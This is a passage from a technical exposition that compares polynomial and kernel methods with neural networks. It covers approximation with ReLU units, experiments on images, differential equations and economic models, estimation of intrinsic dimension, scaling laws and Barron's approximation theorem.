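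The difference is much larger for ReLU units. Chebyshev polynomials are a standard family for approximating functions on an interval, and a sum of them up to degree 14 matches the ReLU to within about 0.02 between −1 and 1. A unit that takes a weighted sum of 100 inputs has 100 weights, but multiplying out that polynomial for the unit gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ products of the inputs.

The polynomial also stops resembling the ReLU outside the interval where it was fitted. At t = 2 the ReLU equals 2, while the polynomial equals about 150,000. Cheng and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer, from each layer's closeness to a polynomial, that networks must extrapolate as badly as polynomials do. A ReLU network grows at most linearly far from the data, so its predictions there may still be wrong, but they don't explode in this way.

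Cheng and colleagues tested a prediction of their claim. Polynomial terms become more collinear as the degree rises, so units in later layers should be more collinear too. They trained small networks on images of digits and computed the variance inflation factor, which measures how well a linear combination of the other units predicts a given one; values above 10 are a common warning sign. From the first layer to the second, the average rose from 3.4 to 15 with ten units per layer and from 4.4 to 54 with 64 units. In the last layer it was more than 10¹³, but that probably has a simpler cause. A classifier's final layer normally outputs probabilities that add up to one, so each output is an exact linear combination of the others. The rise between the hidden layers is real, but it is weak evidence for their claim because many kinds of model produce correlated features.

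Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression*, studied training examples whose outputs are generated by one network and fitted exactly by a second network of the same depth. For independent inputs and bounded weights, they proved that the second network also predicts well on new inputs once the number of examples passes a threshold. This holds however wide the second network is and however it was trained. The proof uses the fact that both networks are close to polynomials of the same degree. With enough examples, two such polynomials that agree on the training data must agree nearly everywhere.

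This guarantee requires a minimum number of examples. For one layer of squared units on images of 784 pixels, the minimum is 308,505, the number of terms in a quadratic. For ReLU networks, it is a power of the input dimension d, with an exponent that grows like (L/√ε)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and ε the permitted error. Emschwiller and colleagues call this scaling poor. The theorem covers the case where there are enough data for polynomial regression to work too, so it doesn't explain how networks succeed with much less.

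### One task with growing data

Buckman's *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* distinguishes the effect of having too little training data from the effect of using a model that can express too few functions. The task has 256 inputs between −1 and 1 and one numerical output. Buckman trained every model by gradient descent on the squared error, gave them all the same inputs, and increased the number of training examples step by step. Test error is the share of the output's variance that the model fails to explain on new examples.

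| Model | Adjustable weights | Error with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 256 | 58% |
| Linear and squared terms | 512 | 52% |
| All products of two inputs | 33,152 | 33% |
| Small network | about 9,800 | 12% |
| Larger networks | up to about 900,000 | 7% |

With 1,000 examples, the linear model did much better on its training data than on new data. As examples were added, the two errors met and then leveled off, leaving approximation error that more data could not remove. Adding all the products helped at every training set size. The small network still beat the model with products at every size, with less than a third as many weights. Larger networks gained more as the data grew.

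All these models used gradient descent, so the training method can't explain the difference. Computing time was unequal because some runs of the network took 200,000 steps. The next polynomial in the series, a cubic, would have needed 2.9 million terms. Buckman designed the task for teaching and calls it a toy. A target made only of products of two inputs would have favoured the quadratic.

### Images

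Emschwiller and colleagues tested quadratic regression on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each dataset has 60,000 greyscale training images of 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. The single pixels and the products of two different pixels make 307,720 features, too many for least squares on a personal computer. The researchers therefore kept only products of pixels that fit together inside a 3 by 3 square, which left 18,740 features by their count.

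They then drew 1,000 images at random, fitted one regression per class, and repeated this 50 times. Each fit had nearly nineteen times as many features as examples, so the data did not determine its weights. Averaging the 50 sets of weights made the predictions much more reliable. They compared the averaged regression with a network that had two convolutional layers and one ordinary layer, trained by SGD for about the same time.

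| | Quadratic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 26 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| MNIST accuracy | 95.94% | 99.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy | 87.11% | 90.80% |

Emschwiller and colleagues describe the polynomial as only about three percentage points behind the network, but it misread 4.2 times as many digits and 1.4 times as many pictures of clothing. The two models took nearly the same computing time, and neither received compressed inputs. They shared only part of their built-in symmetry. Both used locality by combining nearby pixels first, but the network also shared its weights across the image, while the regression had to learn separate weights for every position.

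On digits, the polynomial overtook the network when the random noise added to each pixel had a standard deviation above 0.3 (pixel values range from 0 to 1), or when a black patch covered more than about 7% of the image. On clothing, it also did better under heavy noise, but it did worse with patches of every size.

Polynomials gain more from compressing the images first than from being restricted to neighbouring pixels. Cheng and colleagues reached 97.1% on MNIST with a quadratic in 26 principal components, which has only 378 terms per class, so digits evidently vary in far fewer ways than the 784 pixels allow.

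CIFAR-10 is a harder test, with 50,000 training images of animals and vehicles, each with 3,072 colour values. Kernels stand in for polynomials here because they can use enormous fixed bases without listing every function in them. In 2020 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared networks with the kernels that correspond to them at infinite width. The kernels did better than fully connected networks, whose design doesn't take account of the layout of an image, but worse than convolutional networks, which have locality and shared weights built in. So training the hidden units doesn't guarantee an advantage over a fixed basis.

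Researchers then built the same structure into kernels. In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues designed a simple convolutional network and a kernel that follows its architecture layer by layer. The network classified 96% of the test images correctly and the kernel 90%, so the kernel made two and a half times as many errors. This is about the closest anyone has come to comparing a fixed and an adaptive basis with the same symmetries. In 2023, Ben Adlam and colleagues enlarged the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images and spread the computation over many processors. Their kernel reached 91.2%, then the record for a pure kernel method.

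The gap in computation is even larger. On CIFAR-10, a kernel method must compare every pair of training images, which is 1.25 billion pairs. In the most accurate kernels, each comparison involves every pixel of one image and every pixel of the other, about a million combinations per layer at full resolution. Keller Jordan reported in 2024 that a network can be trained to 96% accuracy on the same dataset in 46 seconds on a single graphics processor. Some newer kernel methods adapt their similarity measure to the data, so they no longer use a fixed basis.

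### Solving differential equations

When the aim is to solve a known equation, a computer can generate as many training examples as it has time to process. This almost eliminates estimation error, so the remaining error depends on whether the model can represent the solution and whether training finds it.

In 2018 Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E used networks to solve partial differential equations in 100 dimensions. These equations relate a function's value to its rates of change in many variables. Instead of filling in a grid, their method simulates random paths through the space:

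1. It starts each path at the point where the solution u is wanted. The value of u there and its gradient are unknown, so they are adjustable parameters.
2. At each time step the path moves at random. The equation determines how u changes along the path if the gradient of u is known, and a small network supplies an estimate of that gradient.
3. At the final time the value of u is known from the statement of the problem. The loss is the squared difference between that value and the one the simulation arrived at.
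4. SGD adjusts all the parameters, using new random paths at every step.

The error was 0.46% after 1,607 seconds on a laptop for an option-pricing equation with default risk, 0.17% after 330 seconds for an equation from control theory, and 0.30% after 647 seconds for one from the physics of phase changes.

These results give the solution at one starting point; finding it over the whole 100-dimensional space would be far harder. Han and colleagues measured their errors against correct answers obtained by random simulation methods that don't use networks, so networks were not the only way to avoid the curse of dimensionality for these particular equations.

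Polynomials can compete here too if their weights are compressed. With five polynomials in each of 100 variables, a full set of products has 5¹⁰⁰ weights. A tensor train replaces this array of weights with a chain of small arrays, one per variable, that are multiplied together. If each link has size five, the chain needs only about 12,500 numbers. In 2021 Lorenz Richter, Leon Sallandt and Nikolas Nüsken used this method to solve several high-dimensional equations and found a better balance of accuracy and computing time than with networks. The method works when the weights have a pattern that such a chain can capture. The individual polynomials are fixed in advance, but the data determine which combinations the chain can form, so the basis is partly adaptive.

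In low dimensions, the older methods still outperform networks. For equations in one to three space dimensions, Tamara Grossmann and colleagues compared networks with the finite element method, which joins simple polynomials on small patches. The networks did not beat it on speed and accuracy combined in any test.

### Economic models

Economists have used polynomials for decades to solve models of how people save and invest. They solve for a decision rule, a function that gives the best choice in every state of the economy. *Projection Methods for Dynamic Models* (Judd, 2006) introduces the usual technique with the equation y′ = y, where y(0) = 1 and x runs from 0 to 3. The exact solution is eˣ. The method writes y as a weighted sum of basis functions, substitutes it into the equation and chooses the weights that make the residual y′ − y small. A polynomial of degree ten can match eˣ to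 within about 10⁻⁸ over the whole interval.

A network can replace the weighted sum, with the residual still the quantity to minimise. Judd and Schmedders (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Projection Method for Solving Economic Models*, place deep learning in the same family of methods. Choosing between polynomials and networks then means choosing a basis, much as in regression.

The growth model, a standard test case, has two state variables, capital and current productivity. A network with four layers of 128 units learned the model's saving rule in 1.2 seconds on a laptop. The network's choices differed by an average of 0.36% from a reference solution computed on a 50-by-50 grid. Training sometimes diverges and has to be restarted, and here it succeeded on the third attempt.

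A polynomial is far more accurate on a version of this model that has an exact solution. In that version, capital wears out completely each period and households value consumption logarithmically. With typical parameters, next period's capital is then proportional to the cube root of today's. For capital between 0.5 and 1.5 times its long-run level, a polynomial of degree ten reproduces that curve to about one part in 10⁸. It has 11 weights, while the network has about 50,000. The polynomial's error is more than 10,000 times smaller than the network's. The versions of the model differ, and longer training could reduce the network's error, but a gap of this size is typical for smooth functions in low dimension.

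The order reverses as the number of state variables grows. Fernández-Villaverde (2025), in *Deep Learning for Solving Economic Models*, lists projection among the methods that become computationally infeasible for finding global solutions, which hold across the whole range of states. ESCP Business School's *Solving economic models with machine-learning tools* describes how Lilia Maliar, Serguei Maliar and Pablo Winant instead recast such models as nonlinear regression problems for a network. Their earlier paper, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Computational Economists Any Time Soon*, applies this approach to an economy of many households with different wealth. Each household's decision depends on the wealth of all the others, so the decision rule has thousands of inputs. With 2,000 inputs, a full quadratic has about 2 million terms, many of them nearly collinear. The number of weights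 in a network's first layer grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

The choice of training points also helps the network. Accuracy matters mainly in the states the economy visits, which fill a tiny part of the space. Those states depend on the decision rule, which is still unknown. So the computer simulates the economy under its current rule, trains the network on the states that occur, and simulates again with the improved rule.

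Polynomials can also be fitted to simulated states. In 2011 Kenneth Judd, Lilia Maliar and Serguei Maliar did this with regression methods that tolerate collinear terms, and solved a many-country model with hundreds of state variables. In 2017 Johannes Brumm and Simon Scheidegger solved a related model with up to 100 state variables, using sparse grids that add points where the function changes fastest. These models are smooth and rather close to linear, so low degrees or coarse grids are enough. Comparing a network trained on simulated points with a polynomial fitted on a full grid therefore exaggerates the network's advantage, because the training points differ as well as the basis.

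Networks also need more judgement from the user. Beck, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Learning Solutions of DSGE Models* that, even in the growth model, accuracy depends on how the user designs the network and its training. The course notes *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommend checking networks against classical methods and do not expect networks to replace them. These checks are possible only where a classical method still works, so network solutions are hardest to verify in the largest models, where they are most useful.

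### Polynomials that know some physics

Polynomials work well with very many inputs in simulations of molecules and materials, where the task is to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The forces on the atoms follow as derivatives of the energy. Aspirin has 21 atoms, so a general polynomial of degree four in its 63 coordinates has 766,480 terms.

The atomic cluster expansion, which Ralf Drautz introduced in 2019, reduces this number by building in known properties of a molecule's energy. The total energy is a sum of contributions from the atoms, and each contribution depends only on neighbours within a fixed distance. Rotating the molecule or swapping two atoms of the same element must not change the energy.

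To compute one atom's contribution, the method first applies a set of fixed functions φ to the position r of each neighbour relative to that atom, and adds up the results:

A = φ(r₁) + φ(r₂) + φ(r₃) + …

Swapping neighbours doesn't change the sum. The method then multiplies several such sums together. Multiplying out a product of two sums gives a term for every pair of neighbours, and a product of four gives a term for every set of four. With 50 neighbours there are 6.25 million ordered sets of four, including repeats, but the computer only has to add up 50 numbers for each sum. The method then keeps only the combinations of products that rotations leave unchanged. The energy is a weighted sum of these combinations, so least squares gives the weights directly.

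Each training example also provides more than one number to fit. For aspirin, a quantum-mechanical calculation gives one energy and 63 force components, so 1,000 examples provide 64,000 numbers.

On a standard aspirin test with about 1,000 training examples, David Kovács and colleagues obtained an average force error of 17.9 millielectronvolts per ångström with this method in 2021. The error was 44.9 for GAP, a kernel method, and 40.6 for ANI, an earlier type of network. All three models have built-in symmetry under rotations and swaps of identical atoms, so that symmetry does not explain the polynomial's lower error. In 2022 Ilyes Batatia and colleagues used the products of the cluster expansion inside a trained network called MACE, which also passes information between neighbouring atoms. Its error was 6.6. Learned features cut the error by nearly two thirds even after symmetry and locality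 had removed most of the difficulty of high dimension.

Linear models are still attractive for very large simulations because they are fast. In 2021 Kien Nguyen-Cong and colleagues simulated more than a billion carbon atoms with SNAP, a related model that computes energy as a weighted sum of polynomial terms. The total energy depended on over three billion coordinates, but the model used the same short list of weights for every atom, and each atom's contribution depended only on its near neighbours.

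## Do the data have fewer dimensions than they seem to?

The inputs in a dataset often fill only a small part of the space they could occupy. One well-known dataset has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. The pictures differ only in the two angles of the head and the direction of the light, so three numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values. As those three numbers vary, the picture traces out a curved three-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pictures. Mathematicians call such a surface, with any number of dimensions, a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, most real data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension, the intrinsic dimension d\*, is far below d.

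Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two common arguments for the hypothesis. Random pixels almost never form a recognisable scene, and small changes in brightness or contrast turn any photograph into many similar ones. The first argument shows that photographs are rare among all possible images, but a rare set can still extend in every direction, so a measurement is needed to tell whether photographs do.

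### Measuring dimension with distances

The usual way to estimate the dimension of data is to measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a surface of dimension d\*, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of data points inside by about 2^(d\*). Suppose a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at distances R₁ and R₂. If the data are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within R₂, so the chance that R₂/R₁ exceeds a number u is u^(−d\*). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 if d\* = 2 and 1.035 if d\* = 20. The average of log(R₂/R₁) is 1/d\*, so its reciprocal estimates the dimension.

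Pope and colleagues used a version with k neighbours, which averages the logarithm of the distance to the k-th neighbour divided by the distance to each closer one. Their estimates for well-known image datasets were a tiny fraction of the number of pixel values, although they depended on k:

| Dataset | Values per image | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 |
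| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds) | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

To check the method, they produced pictures of dogs with an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input. They varied only ten of them, which limits the intrinsic dimension to at most ten, and the estimates settled near ten.

They used the same generator to test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. A network trained to tell two breeds of dog apart needed more examples to reach a given error as the number of free numbers behind the generated images rose from 16 to 32, 64 and 128. Resizing the images to between 16 and 256 pixels across made little difference, but this is a weak test because enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no new variation. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically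 Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. With 1,000 to 10,000 training images, a generator's output matched held-out images better when the intrinsic dimension was 10 than when it was 100.

### Why the early estimates are probably too low

In high dimension, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away, and the data are no longer evenly spread over such distances. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested three popular estimators, including the one Pope and colleagues used, on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions. All three underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the dimension increased. Ong and colleagues instead average a double logarithm of the distance ratio and calibrate the result on simulated data. Their method recovered the correct dimension of the spheres and gave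 higher values than the older methods for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

They also trained networks to compress each digit to a few numbers and reconstruct it. When they used one of the older estimators to choose how many numbers to keep, the reconstruction error was about 21% higher than with the new estimate. Keeping more numbers than the new estimate did not reduce the error further.

Differences in contrast between photographs also distort the estimate. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) simulated 70-dimensional data whose points also differed in overall amplitude. A leading method, which uses the angles between neighbours as well as the distances, gave an estimate of 22.8 dimensions. The estimate rose to 66.7 after they removed the effect of differences in the average angle.

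The errors can be much larger. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested several methods on artificial data of dimension 900 in a space of 3,072. Two neighbour-based methods were off by 891 and about 825, so their estimates were near 9 and 75. A method that uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, overestimated the dimension, at about 3,071. Osada's own method also uses a diffusion model. The density of slightly noisy data changes little along the surface the data lie on and falls steeply in directions that leave it, so the method counts the directions in which the density changes little. It was off by 12 on a flat surface and 19 on a curved one.

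These failures make it hard to choose between conflicting estimates for real data. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9. In the compression experiment of Ong and colleagues, between 13 and 31 numbers were enough for images of a single digit. Both results could be right, because tiny variations in a stroke barely change the squared reconstruction error, while a method that works at very small distances counts them as dimensions. Noise can also raise the estimates. When Ong and colleagues added slight noise to a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, most of the 14 methods they compared gave between 8 and 11. So intrinsic dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured, and for photographs it is uncertain by a factor of several. Even the high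 estimates for digits, though, are well below the 784 pixels in each image.

### Language is less tidy

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these embeddings lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. For each token, they plotted the number of other tokens within a given radius against that radius, both on logarithmic scales. Near a point on a gently curved manifold, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A statistically significant bend counts as evidence against a manifold.

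They found such bends at 68 of the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of three larger models. That is only about one token in a thousand, but the test can't confirm a manifold at the others. The variation in dimension is stronger evidence against a single manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral 7B, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of at most 9 at small radii, and another quarter had at least 220. The median was 48 at small radii and 6 at larger ones.

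These results depend on a guess at how sharply the surface may curve; Robinson and colleagues say that very strong curvature could also produce the bends. The results also describe the model's vocabulary, while its inputs are long sequences of tokens. In 2023 Eduard Tulchinskii and colleagues treated the embeddings that a language model computes for all the tokens of a text as a cloud of points, and found that the cloud had a dimension of about 9 in several languages with alphabets. That figure describes the variation within one text, not among all the texts a model might receive.

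### What a lower dimension does to the error

In the derivation of Stone's rate, about nhᵈ examples lie within a distance h of the point being predicted. If the data lie on a surface of dimension d\*, the number is about n times h to the power d\*. The rest of the calculation is the same, so for a target with s bounded derivatives the best possible squared error falls like

n^(−2s/(2s+d\*))

The number of pixels no longer appears in the exponent. If the target function has two derivatives, all constants equal one and the k = 20 estimates above are right, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 18,000 examples for MNIST, which has 60,000. It takes 32 million for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000, and 560 billion for ImageNet, whose usual training set has 1.3 million. If the true dimensions are higher, even more examples are needed.

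Low dimension alone is therefore not enough to explain learning from photographs, but it makes other assumptions much more plausible. If the target has five bounded derivatives instead of two, the number of examples needed for ImageNet drops to 200,000. If ImageNet's dimension were 150,528, the target would need nearly 15,000 bounded derivatives to be learnable from 1.3 million examples.

### Proofs for networks trained by gradient descent

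Earlier proofs that networks attain this rate assumed that training finds the network with the lowest training loss, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) removed that assumption in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*. They proved that a network fitted by gradient descent attains the rate with d\*, up to a power of log n, even if the data only lie near the manifold, within a distance that shrinks as n grows.

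Their training procedure has the following steps:

1. Start with a deep network of smooth logistic units and give its inner weights random values. Set the output weights to zero.
2. For each unit beyond the first layer, choose r units in the layer before it at random and delete all its other incoming connections.
3. Run gradient descent on the full training set. Halve each step size until the training loss falls by enough or the step reaches a minimum size.
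4. Stop when the step sizes add up to a fixed total, so that the network doesn't overfit.

The network must be extremely wide. With L layers, the number of units per layer has to grow faster than n to the power (8L·rᴸ⁻¹·(d + 1) + 10), where r is at least 4(s + d)². For three inputs and s = 1, the smallest allowed values, r = 64 and L = 2, give an exponent of 4,106. With 100 examples, that is 10⁸²¹² units per layer. The exponent depends on d, not d\*, so the curse of dimensionality still affects the size of the network, though not the number of examples.

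With three inputs on a curve (d\* = 1) and a million examples, the error bound is 10⁻⁴ multiplied by a logarithmic factor of about 10¹⁶ and an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore describes what happens as n goes to infinity and gives no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes. Kohler and colleagues also tried the method with a far smaller network of 2,000 units per layer. Its error was close to that of a smoothing spline, but the problem had only one input variable, so the experiment did not test the theorem about manifolds.

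In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (April 2026), Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer proved almost the same rate for data exactly on a manifold when successive examples may depend on one another, as in a time series. They point out that learning the inner weights is not important in this line of proofs. The random starting network is so wide that it already contains all the hidden units needed, the relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and gradient descent mainly has to find good output weights. The proofs treat the network much like regression on a fixed, random basis. They show that gradient descent can benefit from low-dimensional data, but not that it needs to learn features to do so.

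### Data that only nearly fit in a small space

Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so strictly speaking their dimension is d. In 2023 Zixuan Zhang and colleagues introduced a weaker notion, effective Minkowski dimension, based on the number of cells of side h needed to cover all but a small fraction of the data. If this number grows like h⁻ᵖ as h shrinks, the dimension is p. More generally, p is the logarithm of the number of cells divided by the logarithm of 1/h, and it may change with h.

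A cloud of points might have width 1 in one direction, 1/2 in the next, then 1/4, and so on for a thousand directions. Cells of side 1/8 divide the first direction into 8, the second into 4 and the third into 2. The cloud is too thin to divide in the other directions, so about 64 cells, or 8², cover it, and its effective dimension is 2. With cells of side 1/16, the number of cells is 1,024 and the effective dimension is 2.5. With cells of side 1/32, the effective dimension is 3.

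Zhang and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data whose variances fall exponentially like this, the effective dimension grows only like the square root of log n. If the variances fall more slowly, as a power of their rank, it grows like a small power of n. They also proved that the number of examples a deep network needs depends on the effective dimension instead of d. As in most such theorems, the network is the one in its class that best fits the data, which gradient descent would not necessarily find.

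### Directions with unequal variance

Unequal variance also determines what a kernel learns first. Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are orthogonal functions on the data, and each has an eigenvalue. The larger a function's eigenvalue, the fewer examples the kernel needs to learn it. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple approximate formula for the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of rotation-invariant kernels.

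The formula uses the principal components of the data. Let γᵢ be the variance of the i-th component and zᵢ its value, rescaled to have variance one. The eigenfunctions are then products of Hermite polynomials, which are the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data and begin with 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. A product with degree α₁ in z₁, α₂ in z₂ and so on has the eigenvalue

λ ≈ c_k · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

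where k is the total degree and the coefficient c_k, which depends on the kernel, usually falls quickly as k rises. A kernel therefore learns low-degree polynomials in the high-variance directions first. For example, suppose c₁ = 0.1 and c₃ = 0.001, and two components have variances 1 and 0.01. A cubic in the first component and a linear function of the second both have an eigenvalue of 0.001, so the kernel needs about as many examples to learn one as the other.

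This qualifies the earlier result that such a kernel needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, which applies to inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If only 30 of 3,072 directions have much variance, the kernel can learn a cubic in those 30 from far fewer examples, but a cubic in the rest still requires too many to be practical.

Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and then applied it to real images. They measured the variances and the weight of each Hermite polynomial in the target, then used known equations for the test error of kernel regression to predict learning curves. The predictions closely matched the measured curves on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-5m, a much larger dataset modelled on CIFAR-10. For artificial polynomial targets, they predicted how many examples the kernel needed to bring the squared error down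 to 0.5, including the constant factor that most theories leave out. The title slightly overstates the result, because measuring the target's polynomial weights requires labels as well as raw inputs.

The formula works less well on simpler data because the distribution of the values is further from Gaussian. It fits CIFAR better than SVHN, SVHN better than MNIST, and tabular data worst. It also fails if the kernel is so narrow that c_k falls too slowly.

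Networks learn in a similar order. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on one Hermite polynomial at a time, in a regime where the hidden units change. Training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, with λ taken from the kernel formula. At least for these targets, the networks still learned functions of high-variance directions faster, even with feature learning.

### Do scaling laws reveal the dimension?

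When engineers enlarge a network or its training set, the loss often falls as a power of the size, N^(−α). Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the intrinsic dimension d\* sets the exponent, with α about 4/d\*. In their picture, a network with N parameters divides the data manifold into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d\*) wide. Within each region, a ReLU network is close to linear. A linear approximation to a smooth function has an error proportional to the square of the region's width, and squaring that error for the loss gives N^(−4/d\*). This is the parameter bound for s = 2 with d\* in place of d.

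Sharma and Kaplan found that the theory agreed well with experiments in which networks learned to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs. In 2021, Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to the number of training examples. They found that merging image classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This supports the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

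The formula is much harder to test on language models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, which implies a dimension of 53. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues obtained 0.34, which implies 12. They used a different training schedule and subtracted a constant for the part of text that no model can predict. The theory concerns the loss above that constant, so 12 is the fairer figure, but the exponent is a poor way to measure dimension when such choices change the result fourfold. Independent estimates of the dimension are a weak check. Sharma and Kaplan took theirs from the activations inside GPT-type models, so the estimates describe a trained model's representation of text. They also relied on distances between neighbours, which can give badly wrong estimates in high dimension. And if the target has extra structure that the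 network can exploit, the exponent may exceed 4/d\*, and then any dimension above 12 would also fit.

Other theories predict the same kind of curve without assuming a manifold. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), and a model with N parameters has learned roughly N skills, the frequencies of the unlearned skills add up to roughly N^(−α). Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully derived power laws in 2022 from variances that fall as a power of their rank. Their account is compatible with the manifold picture, because on a smooth manifold a kernel's eigenvalues also fall as a power that depends on d\*. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

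### Fixed methods adapt too

The main objection to low-dimensional data as an explanation is that older methods benefit from it too. A nearest-neighbour average uses only distances, so the number of examples in a neighbourhood depends on the dimension of the surface the data lie on. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that this method attains the rate with d\* for targets of bounded slope, without requiring d\* as an input. Peter Bickel and Bo Li had shown in 2007 that local linear regression does the same for targets with two derivatives, if the neighbourhood has the right size. Thomas Hamm and Ingo Steinwart later proved similar rates for Gaussian kernels. Even ordinary polynomials benefit when the data lie near a flat subspace, because principal component analysis can remove the surplus variables first.

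So the hypothesis helps explain how any method can learn from photographs, but not why networks do it better. Pope and colleagues concluded that deep networks exploit the low dimension of images, but they trained only networks in their learning experiments, so they could not tell whether a kernel would have gained as much. Shankar and colleagues gave a network and its matching kernel the same images, with the same intrinsic dimension, and the kernel was still clearly less accurate.

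Networks may have an advantage when the variation in the inputs is a poor guide to what matters for the output. In 2020 Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues showed that kernels largely avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target depends on the same few directions in which the inputs vary most, but face it if the variance is spread evenly. They then added noise to the fine detail of images, which left the objects recognisable but gave the uninformative directions more variance. Kernels lost much more accuracy than networks did.

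## What does a network gain by choosing its own basis functions?

Unlike a kernel, a network can align its hidden units with the directions that matter for the output. Barron (1993) proved in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that, for a certain class of target functions, the error of the best two-layer network falls at the same rate in any number of dimensions as units are added. With any fixed basis, the rate gets slower as the dimension grows.

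### Barron's theorem

Barron described a target by the waves it contains. A wave cos(ω·x + θ) varies in only one direction of the input space, which the list of frequencies ω determines, and it oscillates faster the larger the length |ω|. The Fourier transform f̂ expresses the target as a sum of such waves, usually infinitely many, and |f̂(ω)| is the strength of each. Barron multiplied each strength by the frequency and added up the results:

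C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

C_f is small if the target consists mainly of low-frequency waves. For a single wave cos(ω·x), it equals |ω|, regardless of the number of inputs.

The hidden units in the theorem are sigmoidal, meaning that σ rises from 0 to 1 like a smoothed step. Suppose all the inputs lie within a distance r of the origin. Then for every m there is a two-layer network with m hidden units whose average squared error is at most

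(2rC_f)²/m

A note added in proof improves this bound to (rC_f)²/m. Doubling the number of units halves the bound in any dimension. The network has (d + 2)m + 1 parameters, so for a given m, its size grows only linearly with d.

The proof is a sampling argument, which Barron credits to the mathematician Bernard Maurey:

1. Pick a wave at random, with probability proportional to |ω| |f̂(ω)|, and form the function (C_f/|ω|)·[cos(ω·x + θ) − cos θ], where θ is the phase of that wave in the target. The factor C_f/|ω| compensates for picking fast waves more often, so the average over all possible picks is exactly f(x) − f(0).
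2. Between the origin and x, the cosine changes by at most |ω·x|, which is at most r|ω|. Every function that step 1 can produce therefore lies between −rC_f and rC_f.
3. Pick m waves independently and average their functions. The variance of an average of m independent quantities is 1/m times the variance of one, so the expected squared error is at most (rC_f)²/m.
4. At least one set of picks must do as well as the expectation. That set gives a network with m cosine units.
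5. To get sigmoidal units, build each wave from many small steps up and down, whose heights add up to at most 2rC_f. The target is then an average of steps, and the same sampling gives the bound (2rC_f)²/m. A steep sigmoid is nearly a step.

Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Here the population of possible waves grows enormously with d, but the number of draws needed for a given accuracy depends only on rC_f.

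### The limit for every fixed basis

Barron also proved a lower bound for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube. For any m functions fixed in advance, the best weighted sum of them has a squared error of at least order m^(−2/d) for some target in the class. With m = 1,000 and d = 100, and with constants dropped, the network's rate of 1/m gives 0.001, while m^(−2/d) gives about 0.87. Reaching 0.001 with fixed functions would take 10¹⁵⁰ of them.

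These numbers compare rates, not actual errors, and the constant in the lower bound shrinks like 1/d². Applying Barron's argument directly to d = 100 gives a more realistic comparison. The argument uses the waves cos(2πk·x), where k is a list of non-negative whole numbers that add up to at most p. These waves are orthogonal, and there are as many of them as terms in a polynomial of degree p, which is 5,151 for p = 2 and 176,851 for p = 3. A basis of m functions can capture at most half of the total squared size of 2m orthogonal functions of equal size, so it misses at least half of the squared size of at least one of them. If that wave is scaled to the largest size the class allows, the squared error is at least C²/(4πp)², where C is the largest C_f in the class.

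The table gives the resulting bounds as multiples of C². For the cube, C_f weights each wave by the largest value of |ω·x| in the cube instead of by r|ω|, so the network's bound is C²/m.

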